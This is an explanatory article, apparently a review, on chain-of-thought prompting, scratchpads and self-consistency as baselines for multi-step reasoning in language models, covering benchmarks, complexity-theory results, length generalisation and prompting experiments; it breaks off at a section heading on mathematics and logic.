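# Chain-of-thought prompting, self-consistency and scratchpads as baselines for multi-step reasoning, and how many demonstrations they need

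## What are these methods, and why are they used as baselines?

A large language model is a program trained to continue text. Given an arithmetic or logic question, it can answer at once or write out intermediate steps first. In 2021 and 2022, researchers at Google and their colleagues introduced three simple ways to elicit and use these steps: scratchpads, chain-of-thought prompting and self-consistency. None of them needs a new kind of model, and most need no extra training. Because they are easy to run, anyone who proposes a more elaborate reasoning method usually has to show that it does better.

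### Tokens, prompts and decoding

A model's input and output are made up of tokens, which are short strings of characters such as a word, part of a word or a digit. In *Show Your Work*, the paper that introduced scratchpads, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) put spaces between the digits of each number so that every digit became a separate token. The prompt is the text given to the model. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can handle at once, including both prompt and output.

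There are two common ways to adapt a model to a task. Fine-tuning trains it further on examples of the task, typically thousands or more, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its output. In-context learning does not change the weights. The prompt contains an instruction, some solved examples, or both, and the model continues from there. Each solved example is called a demonstration (many papers say "exemplar" or "shot"). Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, used this approach to test GPT-3, OpenAI's model of that year. They called a prompt with several demonstrations few-shot and a prompt with none zero-shot. Despite the word "learning", they left open whether the model learns a new task from the demonstrations or recognises one from its training.

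At every step the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so each prompt gives one output. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, after adjusting them with a setting called the temperature, T. Each probability p becomes proportional to p^(1/T), so values of T below 1 sharpen the probabilities and values above 1 flatten them. If two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, T = 1 leaves them unchanged and T = 0.5 changes them to roughly 0.94 and 0.06. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, so papers often write T = 0 for greedy decoding.

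### One problem in six formats

Suppose Ana has 3 boxes of 4 pens and gives away 5 pens. How many are left? The answer is 12 − 5 = 7.

Direct prompting, also called standard or vanilla prompting, asks for the answer without intermediate steps. If the prompt includes demonstrations, each one pairs a question with only its answer.

A scratchpad is intermediate computation that the model writes in a fixed layout, after the input and before the answer. For a sum such as 29 + 57, Nye and colleagues had the model write out the addition column by column, including the carry, between markers that open and close the scratchpad. They mostly taught the layout by fine-tuning, though in some experiments they only showed it in the prompt.

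*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used ordinary sentences instead. Its method, few-shot chain of thought, takes a normal few-shot prompt and inserts the reasoning steps between each question and its answer. A large enough model then writes similar steps for the new question. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) removed the demonstrations and put "Let's think step by step" after the question. This zero-shot version calls the model twice, first to produce the steps and then, with those steps added to the prompt, to produce the answer in a usable form.

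Scratchpads and chains of thought differ little, and *Learning to Reason and Memorize with Self-Notes* (Lanchantin, Toshniwal and colleagues, 2023) uses both names for the same baseline. The paper's own method, Self-Notes, differs in where the model writes its working. The model can pause at any point while processing the problem to write a note, which stays in the context for later steps to use.

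| Format | What the prompt contains | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | The pen problem | 7 |
| Scratchpad | The pen problem, for a model that has been trained on the layout or shown it | total: 3 × 4 = 12; left: 12 − 5 = 7; answer: 7 |
| Few-shot chain of thought | A demonstration, then the pen problem. The demonstration: "Tom bakes 2 trays of 6 rolls and sells 4. How many are left? 2 trays of 6 rolls is 12 rolls. 12 − 4 = 8. The answer is 8." | "3 boxes of 4 pens is 12 pens. 12 − 5 = 7. The answer is 7." |
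| Zero-shot chain of thought | The pen problem, then "Let's think step by step." | "Each box has 4 pens, so 3 boxes have 12. Ana gives away 5, which leaves 7." A second call then returns 7. |
| Self-Notes | Demonstrations with notes in them, then the pen problem | The parts in italics: There are 3 boxes of 4 pens. *(3 × 4 = 12 pens)* Ana gives away 5 pens. *(12 − 5 = 7 left)* How many are left? *7* |
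| Self-consistency | The few-shot chain-of-thought prompt, run three times with sampling | Three chains of thought, ending in 7, 7 and 17; the vote returns 7 |

Self-consistency, in the last row, is a way of using chains of thought rather than writing them. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) replaced greedy decoding with sampling, mostly at a temperature of 0.7, so that the same prompt produced different chains. A program then extracts the final answer from each chain and returns the most frequent one. If the sampled answers are a₁ to aₘ, the method picks the value a that maximises Σ 1(aᵢ = a), where 1(·) is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In the pens example, 7 scores two, and 17, from a chain that added the 5 pens instead of subtracting them, scores one. Wang and colleagues hypothesised that correct chains tend to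 reach the same answer even when their reasoning differs, while incorrect chains tend to reach different answers.

Answer extraction is the rule a program uses to find the final answer in a model's output. Wang and colleagues took the first number after the words "The answer is". The choice of rule can decide a result. When Nye and colleagues asked a model to trace short computer programs from a few demonstrations, it kept giving the final value under a different variable name from the one the scoring program checked. Its accuracy was roughly zero under the original rule and 26.5% after they changed the rule.

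### Demonstrations and samples

Two numbers describe most of these set-ups: k, the number of demonstrations in the prompt, and m, the number of answers sampled for each question. They vary independently, but are easy to confuse because raising either one can be described as "giving the model more". Wang and colleagues' arithmetic experiments mostly used k = 8 and m = 40. Basic zero-shot chain of thought has k = 0 and m = 1.

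Demonstrations add input tokens, while samples multiply output tokens. Suppose a demonstration with its chain of thought takes 100 tokens, and so does an answer. Going from k = 0 to k = 8 adds 800 input tokens per question, while going from m = 1 to m = 40 raises the output from 100 tokens to 4,000. In *GPQA Diamond*, the evaluation company Vals AI's table of results on a science test, the five top-scoring models cost three to six times as much per output token as per input token. At a ratio of five, all eight demonstrations cost about as much as one and a half extra answers.

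Demonstrations can be cheaper still, because the same ones precede every question and a provider can store and reuse the processed text. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond*, a similar table from another evaluator, lists these cached tokens separately from fresh input, reasoning and answer tokens. The token count leaves out the labour of writing or choosing the demonstrations; Wei and colleagues wrote their main set of eight by hand. Space also used to matter, because GPT-3's context window held 2,048 tokens, into which Brown and colleagues could typically fit between 10 and 100 demonstrations.

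### What a baseline is for

A baseline is the result that a new method has to beat. A score of 85% is hard to judge without one. If adding a single sentence to the prompt gets the same model to 84%, the extra point does not justify weeks of training or dozens of calls per question. The comparison is only valid if both methods use the same model, the same questions and, as far as possible, the same budget.

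These methods became baselines one after another. Wei and colleagues compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct few-shot prompting. Wang and colleagues then used chain-of-thought prompting with greedy decoding as their baseline. They reused Wei and colleagues' demonstrations to keep the prompts the same. Lanchantin and colleagues compared Self-Notes with both direct answers and a scratchpad.

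The choice of baseline can make a method look much better than it is. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, Kojima and colleagues got 17.7% from one model with zero-shot direct prompting and 93.0% from the same model with eight-shot chain of thought. A hypothetical new method that scored 85% would be nearly five times as accurate as the first baseline but 8 percentage points worse than the second. Leaving out a baseline can have a similar effect. Kojima and colleagues pointed out that the original chain-of-thought paper gave no zero-shot results, so readers could not tell how much the demonstrations contributed.

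Budget is harder to equalise. If a method calls the model forty times and beats a single greedy answer, its whole advantage may come from the forty calls, so self-consistency with m = 40 would be a fairer baseline. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, a September 2026 survey by Cai, Wang and colleagues, still lists evaluation at matched budgets among the central open problems.

### The test sets

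Six sets of questions, and one subset, come up again and again.

- GSM8K has about 8,500 grade-school word problems, each taking 2 to 8 steps of basic arithmetic. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, had people write them from scratch, and thought a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every one.
- MultiArith goes back to Roy and Roth (2016), in *Solving General Arithmetic Word Problems*. Its problems are short but need more than one operation, like the pen problem, and *The Gap of Semantic Parsing* (2018), a survey of such sets, counts 600 of them.
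- CSQA, short for CommonsenseQA, tests everyday knowledge more than calculation. Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018), in *CommonsenseQA*, collected 12,247 multiple-choice questions from crowd-workers. One asks where a person who wants to be among people might go, and offers a desert, a race track and "populated areas" among its five options.
- MATH, from Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, holds 12,500 high-school competition problems in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. MATH-500 is a subset of 500 test problems, drawn at random according to *Principled Thoughts for Latent Recursive LLM Systems* (2026).
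- AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a yearly contest for strong school students. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, describes the 2025 edition: two papers of 15 problems, with a whole number from 0 to 999 as every answer.
- GPQA Diamond consists of 198 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It is the hardest part of a set of 448 on which, as *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports, subject experts scored 65% and skilled outsiders with web access 34%.

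A difference in scores is less reliable on a smaller benchmark. One question changes the score by about 0.1 percentage points on GSM8K's test split of roughly a thousand questions, 0.5 points on GPQA Diamond, and 3.3 points on a year's AIME.

### Instruction-tuned models, reasoning models and tests near their ceiling

The early experiments used models such as GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, most of which wrote out steps only when a prompt led them to. The two kinds of model that matter for current use are instruction-tuned models and reasoning models. An instruction-tuned model has been trained to follow requests, but not specifically to reason at length before answering. A reasoning model has also been trained to do that, usually by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards outputs that reach the right result. It writes a long chain of thought whether or not the prompt asks for one. *Evaluating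 Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) studied mostly open-weight reasoning models and found that reasoning made up over 90% of the text they produced on mathematics and science questions.

Some models have a "thinking" mode that can be turned on or off. In Vals AI's table, Claude Opus 4.5 used about 2,000 tokens per question with the mode off and 10,500 with it on, and scored about six points higher with it on. The label does not always predict token use or score, though. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 6,300 tokens in either mode and scored five points higher in the one marked "nonthinking".

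Current models solve nearly all the problems in the older sets. MultiArith was the first to be solved, when Wang and colleagues reached 100% on it in 2022. For GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from their fine-tuning results that a model would need 10^16 parameters (adjustable weights) to solve 80% of the problems. Two years later, *TinyGSM* (2023) reported 81.5% from a pair of models with 1.3 billion parameters each, one to write several candidate solutions and the other, a verifier, to choose among them. On MATH, Hendrycks and colleagues' models scored between 3% and 7% in 2021, whereas Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark* lists GPT-5 at 99.4% on the 500-problem subset. Vals AI's *MATH 500* lists GPT-5 at 96.0%. This gap of 17 problems probably comes from settings, prompts or answer extraction, and it is larger than many of the improvements a new method could still show on the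 subset.

Models are also nearing the maximum score on harder benchmarks. Three models in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) score between 97% and 99% on AIME 2026. Vals AI has stopped running GPQA Diamond on new models, with the best score at 95.45% on September 1, 2026. A prompting method can add at most three points to a score of 97%, but it had much more room to improve on Wei and colleagues' direct-prompting baseline for PaLM on GSM8K, which was about 18%.

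## Why does writing out intermediate steps help, and what did scratchpads achieve?

Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that pass text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer uses a mechanism called attention to bring information from earlier positions in the text to each position, then does a small calculation with it. After the last layer, the model outputs one token. A 40-layer model therefore uses the same 40 layers to produce its next token whether the question is 2 + 2 or the product of two ten-digit numbers, and if it answers immediately, it cannot do more computation for the harder question. Nye and colleagues thought this partly explained why language models did badly at long sums and at predicting the output of programs.

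Writing out steps gets around the limit because every token the model writes becomes input when it generates the next one. A result that took all 40 layers to reach is available to the first layer on the next pass.

### What written steps add in theory

To find out where one of five cups in a row ends up after n shuffles of all five, a person would follow the shuffles in order and keep track of the current arrangement. A transformer that answers at once has to process the whole list of shuffles in a fixed number of layers, however long the list is. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the difference as one of serial computation. Without written steps, the model's depth limits how many operations can depend on one another in sequence, and writing T steps raises that number to T.

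Complexity theory makes this more exact. Earlier work had placed transformers that answer without intermediate steps inside TC⁰, the class of problems that constant-depth circuits can solve with a number of gates at most polynomial in the input length n. These circuits use AND, OR, NOT and "majority" gates, which output 1 if most of their inputs are 1. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) examines how the class of problems a transformer can solve changes with the number of steps it writes.

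| Steps written for an input of length n | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most the problems that a computer can solve with a logarithmic amount of memory |
| About n | Everything a finite-state machine can, and possibly more |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly P, the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed set. Five cups have 120 arrangements, so a machine with 120 states can track them, and so can a transformer that writes about n tokens. Writing only a few steps helps much less. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) lists a tighter limit for about log n steps, which is again TC⁰.

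Merrill and Sabharwal proved the result in the last row by having the transformer simulate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each written token records one step of the machine: its new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To read the current symbol, the transformer adds up the recorded moves to get the machine's position, then looks up what the machine wrote the last time it was there. The written steps therefore supply memory as well as extra computing time.

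These results limit the numbers inside the transformer to about log n bits, and the constructions use an idealised form of attention and a slightly generalised version of the usual normalisation step. Theorists generally believe that P is much larger than TC⁰, but no one has proved that it is larger at all, and Kolaitis and Sengupta listed the question as open in August 2026. Li and colleagues avoided assuming that P is larger by limiting the transformer's numbers to a constant number of bits. Without written steps, such a transformer provably cannot tell whether a long string contains an even number of 1s. With polynomially many steps, it can compute anything that a polynomial-size circuit can, using about one token per gate. However, their result allows a different transformer for each input length.

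Merrill and Sabharwal point out that proofs of this kind show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. They also doubt that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps would be practical.

Li and colleagues tested whether small transformers could learn such procedures, using the cup problem among others. Models that answered immediately mostly stayed at about 20% accuracy, no better than guessing one of five positions. Models that wrote down the arrangement after each shuffle solved the problem. Written steps also add correct answers to the training data. To test whether this explained the improvement, they trained other models to predict the same intermediate arrangements without feeding them back in as input. Those models did not solve the problem well either, so the extra training signal cannot account for the gain.

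### How a scratchpad adds 29 and 57

Nye and colleagues lay out addition the way it is taught in primary school. For the input 2 9 + 5 7, the model writes four lines in the scratchpad.

| Line | What it records |
|---|---|
| `2 9 + 5 7 , C: 0` | Both numbers, no answer digits yet, and a carry (C) of 0 |
| `2 + 5 , 6 C: 1` | 9 + 7 = 16. The 6 becomes the last digit of the answer, the carry becomes 1, and the 9 and 7 drop out |
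| `, 8 6 C: 0` | 2 + 5 + 1 = 8. The 8 goes in front of the 6, and no digits remain to be added |
| `0 8 6` | The final carry, 0, goes in front |

After the closing marker, the model writes the answer, 8 6. Each line requires at most adding two digits and a carry, and copying the rest. A direct answer is harder because the model has to write the leftmost digit first, and that digit can depend on a carry from the far right. For example, 45,556 + 54,443 is 99,999, but raising the last digit of either number by one makes the sum 100,000 and changes every digit of the answer.

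Nye and colleagues expected other benefits too. Written text can hold intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to keep in its internal activations. Writing a definite digit at each step should stop small numerical errors from building up. A researcher can also read the scratchpad, see where the model went wrong and revise its layout.

### What the first experiments found

Nye and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models with between 2 million and 1 billion parameters on 100,000 addition problems with numbers of one to eight digits. Above a certain size, models with a scratchpad could solve new problems of the same lengths, while even the largest model without one could not. On numbers with nine and ten digits, which were absent from the training data, direct answering failed completely, but scratchpad accuracy rose steadily with model size.

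They also ran a control similar to Li and colleagues', in which they trained models with the scratchpad and then trained them again to answer directly. The scratchpad training brought no significant benefit, so the models needed to write the steps when answering.

The other experiments covered polynomials and Python programs. For −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1, the scratchpad lists the value of each term (−7, 7 and 5) before the total, 5. For a program, the scratchpad is a trace, which lists each line in the order the computer would run it, with the values of the variables at that point.

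| Task | How the model learned the format | Direct | Scratchpad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomials | 4 demonstrations, 137 billion parameters | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| Polynomials | Fine-tuning, 8 billion parameters | 31.8% | 50.7% |
| Synthetic Python | 3 demonstrations, 137 billion parameters | 11% | 26.5% |
| Synthetic Python | Fine-tuning, 137 billion parameters | 20% | 41.5% |
| Real Python | Fine-tuning on 374 tasks, 137 billion parameters | 10.3% | 5.1% |
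| Real Python | The same, plus 17,000 programs written by the model | 5.1% | 17.3% |

The scratchpad roughly doubled accuracy in the first four rows, but from a low base. With four demonstrations, the large model still got about 80% of the polynomials wrong. A fine-tuned model one-seventeenth the size did better even when it answered directly, so training on the task helped more there than the scratchpad did. The 26.5% also depends on the more lenient scoring rule for variable names, which Nye and colleagues applied only to the scratchpad.

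The synthetic programs were very simple, with small whole numbers, loops and if-statements. For a more realistic test, Nye and colleagues used programs that people had written for a set of programming problems, with strings, lists, library functions and recursion. Each task had three test inputs, and a model had to get all three right to solve it. After training on only 374 tasks, direct prediction solved about twice as many test tasks as the scratchpad, although the scratchpad got slightly more individual answers right (24.6% against 22.0%).

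With more training data, the scratchpad overtook direct prediction. Nye and colleagues had the model write 80 candidate programs for each training task, discarded those that crashed and ran the rest to obtain correct traces. The candidates did not have to solve the original task, because any program that runs has a correct trace. Adding the 17,000 new programs more than tripled the scratchpad's task score, to 17.3%, while direct prediction's score fell by half. Adding about 670,000 traces of programs submitted to coding problems and 9 million single-line examples raised the scratchpad's score to 26.6%. There is no direct-prediction result for that larger mixture, so the best comparison is the scratchpad's 17.3% against the 10.3% that direct prediction reached with less data.

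Training on the full mixture reduced the share of tasks for which the model could write a correct program from 62% to 54%. The model could generate only 512 tokens, so Nye and colleagues tested it on the 212 of 500 tasks whose traces fitted within that limit.

### Why longer inputs remained difficult

Models fine-tuned to use a scratchpad can still fail on problems longer than those they trained on. The results with nine and ten digits had suggested that scratchpads might let models add numbers of any length, as a person who has learned column addition can. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022), a group that included some of the same Google researchers, fine-tuned models to find the parity of a string of bits, meaning whether it has an odd or even number of 1s. The scratchpad recorded the running parity after each bit. The models did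 well at the lengths they had trained on but badly on longer strings, where even the early steps went wrong. Anil and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned to pick out the right bit when the input contained many others.

Prompting worked better than fine-tuning on parity. Anil and colleagues rephrased the task as a series of coin flips, and after a few short demonstrations a 128-billion-parameter model could follow as many as 20 flips with accuracy well above chance. When they combined demonstrations with fine-tuning, the error rate per step stayed roughly constant along the scratchpad. On a second task, tracking true-or-false variables through a program, adding demonstrations to the fine-tuning made little difference. Even with a constant error rate per step, accuracy falls as the scratchpad gets longer. If each step has an independent error rate e, the chance of getting all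 n steps right is (1 − e)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, that is 82% for 20 steps and 37% for 100. Cai and colleagues describe a related problem in current systems, where later steps tend to stay consistent with an early mistake and reinforce it.

In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) later gave a transformer a list of links between 24 points and asked whether two of the points were connected. A scratchpad that traced a path from point to point made the task easy to learn. But after training on paths of 6 steps, the model failed on paths of 12, because it had learned the number of steps along with the procedure. Their inductive scratchpad prevents this by showing the model only the question and the latest step, and by restarting the position numbers at each step, so the twelfth step looks just like the second. Nye and colleagues' addition layout already put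 everything needed for the next line into the current one, but the model could still attend to older lines and come to depend on them.

With the inductive scratchpad, models trained on strings of up to 30 bits could find the parity of strings of 50 to 55 bits. For addition, one version generalized from 10 digits to 18 and another from 4 to 26, though the second needed a less natural input format. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) combined a scratchpad with position numbers that link related digits. Models trained to add up to 10 numbers of up to 10 digits each could add as many as 30 numbers of 30 digits each. The method works only if the researcher already knows the task's structure and can build it into the format.

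Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason for the difficulty in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*. They found that, under an idealised form of training with standard position encodings and a fixed vocabulary, a transformer with written steps can reliably extend what it learns to longer inputs only for problems in TC⁰. The extra power in Merrill and Sabharwal's results therefore does not carry over to a model that has to learn from short examples and work on long ones. The obstacles are copying long strings and finding the most recent value of something that has changed several times.

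Kraus and colleagues proposed two changes to the format. The first attaches unique labels, called "signposts", to the items in the input and repeats them in the steps. The second, a value-change format, records both the old and the new value whenever a value changes. They trained small transformers on lengths of up to 30 and tested them on lengths of up to 60. On parity, the value-change format worked at twice the training length, where an ordinary chain failed. On shuffles of five items, signposts extended the range to 1.7 times the training length, and adding value changes improved accuracy further. Signposts in few-shot prompts also generally helped three pretrained open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, especially on longer problems. Anil and colleagues' coin-flip prompts had numbered every flip in both the question and the solution, which may partly explain why they worked.

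The size of each written step also matters. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, Kasliwal (2026) replaced a division scratchpad that required guessing large multiples with ordinary digit-by-digit long division. Accuracy on single-digit division rose from 4.0% to 86.7%, although Kasliwal also changed the order of the training material. Multiplication still failed. The model got the partial products right, but the scratchpad then required it to add as many as nine of them in a single step. A step that is too large brings back the original problem of fitting too much work into one pass. Accuracy also fell to zero on four-digit numbers, which the training data did not include.

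A good format can also speed up learning. In *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), a model needed about 60,000 training steps to learn addition without a scratchpad, 10,000 with one that split the numbers by place value, and 1,000 with a more detailed version. It still did not learn the digits from right to left, the order used in written addition. Training on correct steps therefore does not ensure that a model learns the procedure as a person would.

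Other recent work also finds that written steps help with unfamiliar problems but do not guarantee success. *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) reports that reasoning traces almost always improved generalisation, and that problems with deeper structure were harder than those that were only longer. In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), models trained on full solutions to puzzles of sizes 1 to 7 attempted sizes 8 to 10, and success depended more on the kind of puzzle than on model size. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) reports that earlier work on arithmetic handled problems two to three times as long as those in training, with high but imperfect accuracy.

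### From fixed layouts to reasoning models

Nye and colleagues had to supply every intermediate line of the training data, which they saw as a limitation. They proposed using reinforcement learning instead, with a reward for correct answers that shrinks as the scratchpad gets longer. Today's reasoning models are close to this proposal, and they write in ordinary language rather than a researcher-designed layout. Their extra computation still comes from tokens that they write and then read back.

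Rewarding only the final answer may not teach a model useful steps. Abbe and colleagues proved that, for a version of their connection task and under technical assumptions, a transformer starting from random weights cannot learn efficiently if nothing guides the content of its scratchpad. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) gives a more favourable result for a different task, following links along a chain. Small transformers rewarded only for final answers learned to follow the chain one link at a time, and then solved every test problem, including problems more complex than any in training. The training data had to include enough simple cases. Those cases probably give the model early successes to build on, which Abbe and colleagues' task does not provide.

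Reasoning models also start with an advantage over transformers with random weights, because their pretraining text contains many worked solutions. They still have to handle long chains of steps, and some researchers are trying to limit how much text the model has in view at once, as the inductive scratchpad does. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested a model that periodically summarises its reasoning. On Sudoku puzzles, its total reasoning could grow orders of magnitude longer than in the training examples while each segment stayed about the same length. The paper considers this much easier than handling longer inputs, where large extensions remain hard to achieve reliably.

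## How much does chain-of-thought prompting add, and on which tasks?

A scratchpad needs its own layout for each task, and usually fine-tuning to teach it. Wei and colleagues used neither. They used the same eight handwritten demonstrations for four of their five sets of word problems. For the fifth, AQuA, which is multiple choice, they used four solved examples from its training data. They tested five families of models: GPT-3 (in versions that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions) and Codex from OpenAI, and LaMDA, PaLM and UL2 from Google. They used greedy decoding for all of them, with few-shot direct prompting as the baseline.

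### Large gains for large models on long problems

On GSM8K, the hardest of the five sets for direct prompting, the percentage of correct answers changed as follows.

| Model | Parameters | Direct | Chain of thought | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | not given | 19.7 | 63.1 | +43.4 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 | +39.0 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 | +31.3 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 | +20.3 |
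| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 | +7.8 |
| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1 | 4.4 | +0.3 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 | −1.6 |

PaLM's 56.9% narrowly beat the previous record of 55%, set by a fine-tuned GPT-3 with a separate verifier. The smallest models wrote fluent steps that made no sense, and often never reached an answer that a program could extract. Wei and colleagues put the threshold for a benefit at around 100 billion parameters, but in their results PaLM gained 20 points at 62 billion and LaMDA only 8 at 137 billion. Training data or methods probably mattered as well as size.

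The gain also depended on the task. The word problems in SingleOp need only one operation, unlike those in MultiArith. Each cell gives the percentage correct with direct prompting, then with chain of thought.

| Model | SingleOp | MultiArith | CSQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 90.9 → 88.8 | 33.8 → 91.7 | 79.5 → 73.5 |
| Codex | 93.1 → 91.8 | 44.0 → 96.2 | 82.3 → 77.9 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 94.1 → 94.1 | 42.2 → 94.7 | 78.1 → 79.9 |

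The gain could disappear on SingleOp because one-step problems have nothing to break up, or because models that already score above 90% have little room to improve. CSQA helps separate these explanations, since all three models had about 20 points of room there and GPT-3 and Codex still got worse. Chain-of-thought prompting did help on some other tests of everyday knowledge. It raised PaLM's score from 68.6% to 77.8% on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require combining several facts (would a pear sink in water?), and from 80.5% to 95.4% on judging whether a sentence about sport was plausible.

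Wei and colleagues also read some of LaMDA's chains of thought on GSM8K. Of 50 that ended in the right answer, nearly all were sound. Of 50 that ended in a wrong answer, 46% were almost right, with a calculation error or a missing step, and the rest contained a misunderstanding of the problem or became incoherent. Running every equation in PaLM's chains through a calculator raised its score by less than two points, to 58.6%, so most of its remaining errors came from misunderstanding the question or setting up the steps incorrectly.

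### What the steps contribute

A chain of thought includes an equation, makes the output longer, and may help the model use relevant knowledge. Wei and colleagues tested each of these separately with a variant of the prompt. The table gives LaMDA's accuracy in percent. MAWPS is a collection of mostly easier word problems that includes both SingleOp and MultiArith, and the coin-flip task asks whether a coin is still heads up after each of several people either flips it or doesn't.

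| What the model writes | GSM8K | MAWPS | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 43.2 | 49.0 |
| An equation, then the answer | 5.4 | 50.1 | not run |
| A row of dots, then the answer | 6.4 | 41.3 | 50.7 |
| The answer, then the reasoning | 6.1 | 43.6 | 50.2 |
| The reasoning, then the answer | 14.3 | 57.9 | 99.6 |

The equation-only variant tests whether the words around the arithmetic matter. On MAWPS, an equation alone gave about half the gain from a full chain of thought, but on GSM8K it gave none. The words let the model translate a hard question one piece at a time. For example, one GSM8K problem describes a player who scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the next 20. LaMDA's equation took 25% of the 20 minutes instead of 25% of the 4 points. With a chain of thought, LaMDA worked out the second score first and got the right total.

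In the test with dots, extra tokens alone were not enough, which fits the theory that a written step helps because later steps can use its result. But the control is weaker than it looks because the model wrote only one dot for each character of the equation. A full chain in sentences is usually longer, so the dots probably gave the model less extra computation.

In the last variant, the demonstrations gave the same reasoning after the answer, and accuracy stayed at the level of direct prompting. Accuracy should have risen if the reasoning helped only by reminding the model of relevant facts, so the model has to write the steps before the answer to benefit from them.

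### The spread between writers

Two other members of the team wrote chains for the same demonstration questions, without guidance on style. On GSM8K, LaMDA scored 14.3%, 15.5% and 17.6% with the three writers' versions, and about 12.6% with examples by the crowd-workers who wrote the GSM8K training set. With a deliberately terse version, it scored 11.1%. All of these scores were higher than the 6.5% from direct prompting.

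Accuracy on the coin-flip task depended far more on who wrote the demonstrations. The first writer's gave 99.6%, the second's 77.5% and the third's 71.4%. The third writer's had given the best result on GSM8K, so no writer was best on both tasks. The order of the demonstrations accounts for part of the spread. Each figure is an average over five random orders, and the standard deviation across orders was 11 points for the third writer, against 0.3 for the first. Order probably matters because several demonstrations in a row with the same answer push the model towards repeating it.

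In a preliminary test of whether a model could reverse a list of five items, two co-authors could not write a chain-of-thought prompt that worked, but a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly. Failure with one set of demonstrations is therefore weak evidence that chain-of-thought prompting cannot help on a task.

### One instruction in place of eight demonstrations

Demonstrations both prompt the model to write steps and show it what good steps look like. Kojima and colleagues separated these effects by removing the demonstrations and adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Their main model was the same 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that Wei and colleagues had used, and they also used greedy decoding.

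| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Eight demonstrations with answers only | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| The instruction, no demonstrations | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Eight demonstrations with chains of thought | 93.0% | 48.7% |

On both MultiArith and GSM8K, the instruction alone produced about four-fifths of the gain that the eight chains of thought produced over the bare question. Much of the demonstrations' benefit in 2022 came from getting the model to write steps at all. They still added 14 points over the instruction alone on MultiArith and 8 on GSM8K.

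The pattern across tasks resembled Wei and colleagues' results. The instruction raised accuracy at joining the last letters of four words from 0.2% to 57.6%. It made little difference on two sets of simple arithmetic problems, and on CSQA accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. Some of the CSQA errors came after sensible reasoning. Asked what would be necessary for getting in shape, the model listed exercise, diet and sleep and then chose three of the five options. With direct prompting, it had chosen only "exercise".

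One of the largest gains was an artefact of answer extraction. On StrategyQA, accuracy appeared to rise from 12.7% with direct prompting to 54.8% with step-by-step prompting, but guessing on yes-or-no questions should give about 50%. When Kojima and colleagues asked for the final answer with a plainer phrase, direct prompting scored 54.3% and step-by-step prompting 52.3%. The plainer phrase also raised the direct-prompting score on the coin-flip task from 12.8% to 53.8%, but the gain from step-by-step prompting was real there, since it reached about 90% with either phrase.

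The instruction's wording mattered a great deal. On MultiArith, "First," alone scored 77.3%, almost as high as the original sentence, but "Let's think" scored only 57.5%. "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5%, slightly worse than no instruction. With chain-of-thought demonstrations from a different task, CSQA, the model scored only 27.0% on MultiArith, far below its score with the original instruction and no demonstrations.

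### Mathematics, logic and the equals sign

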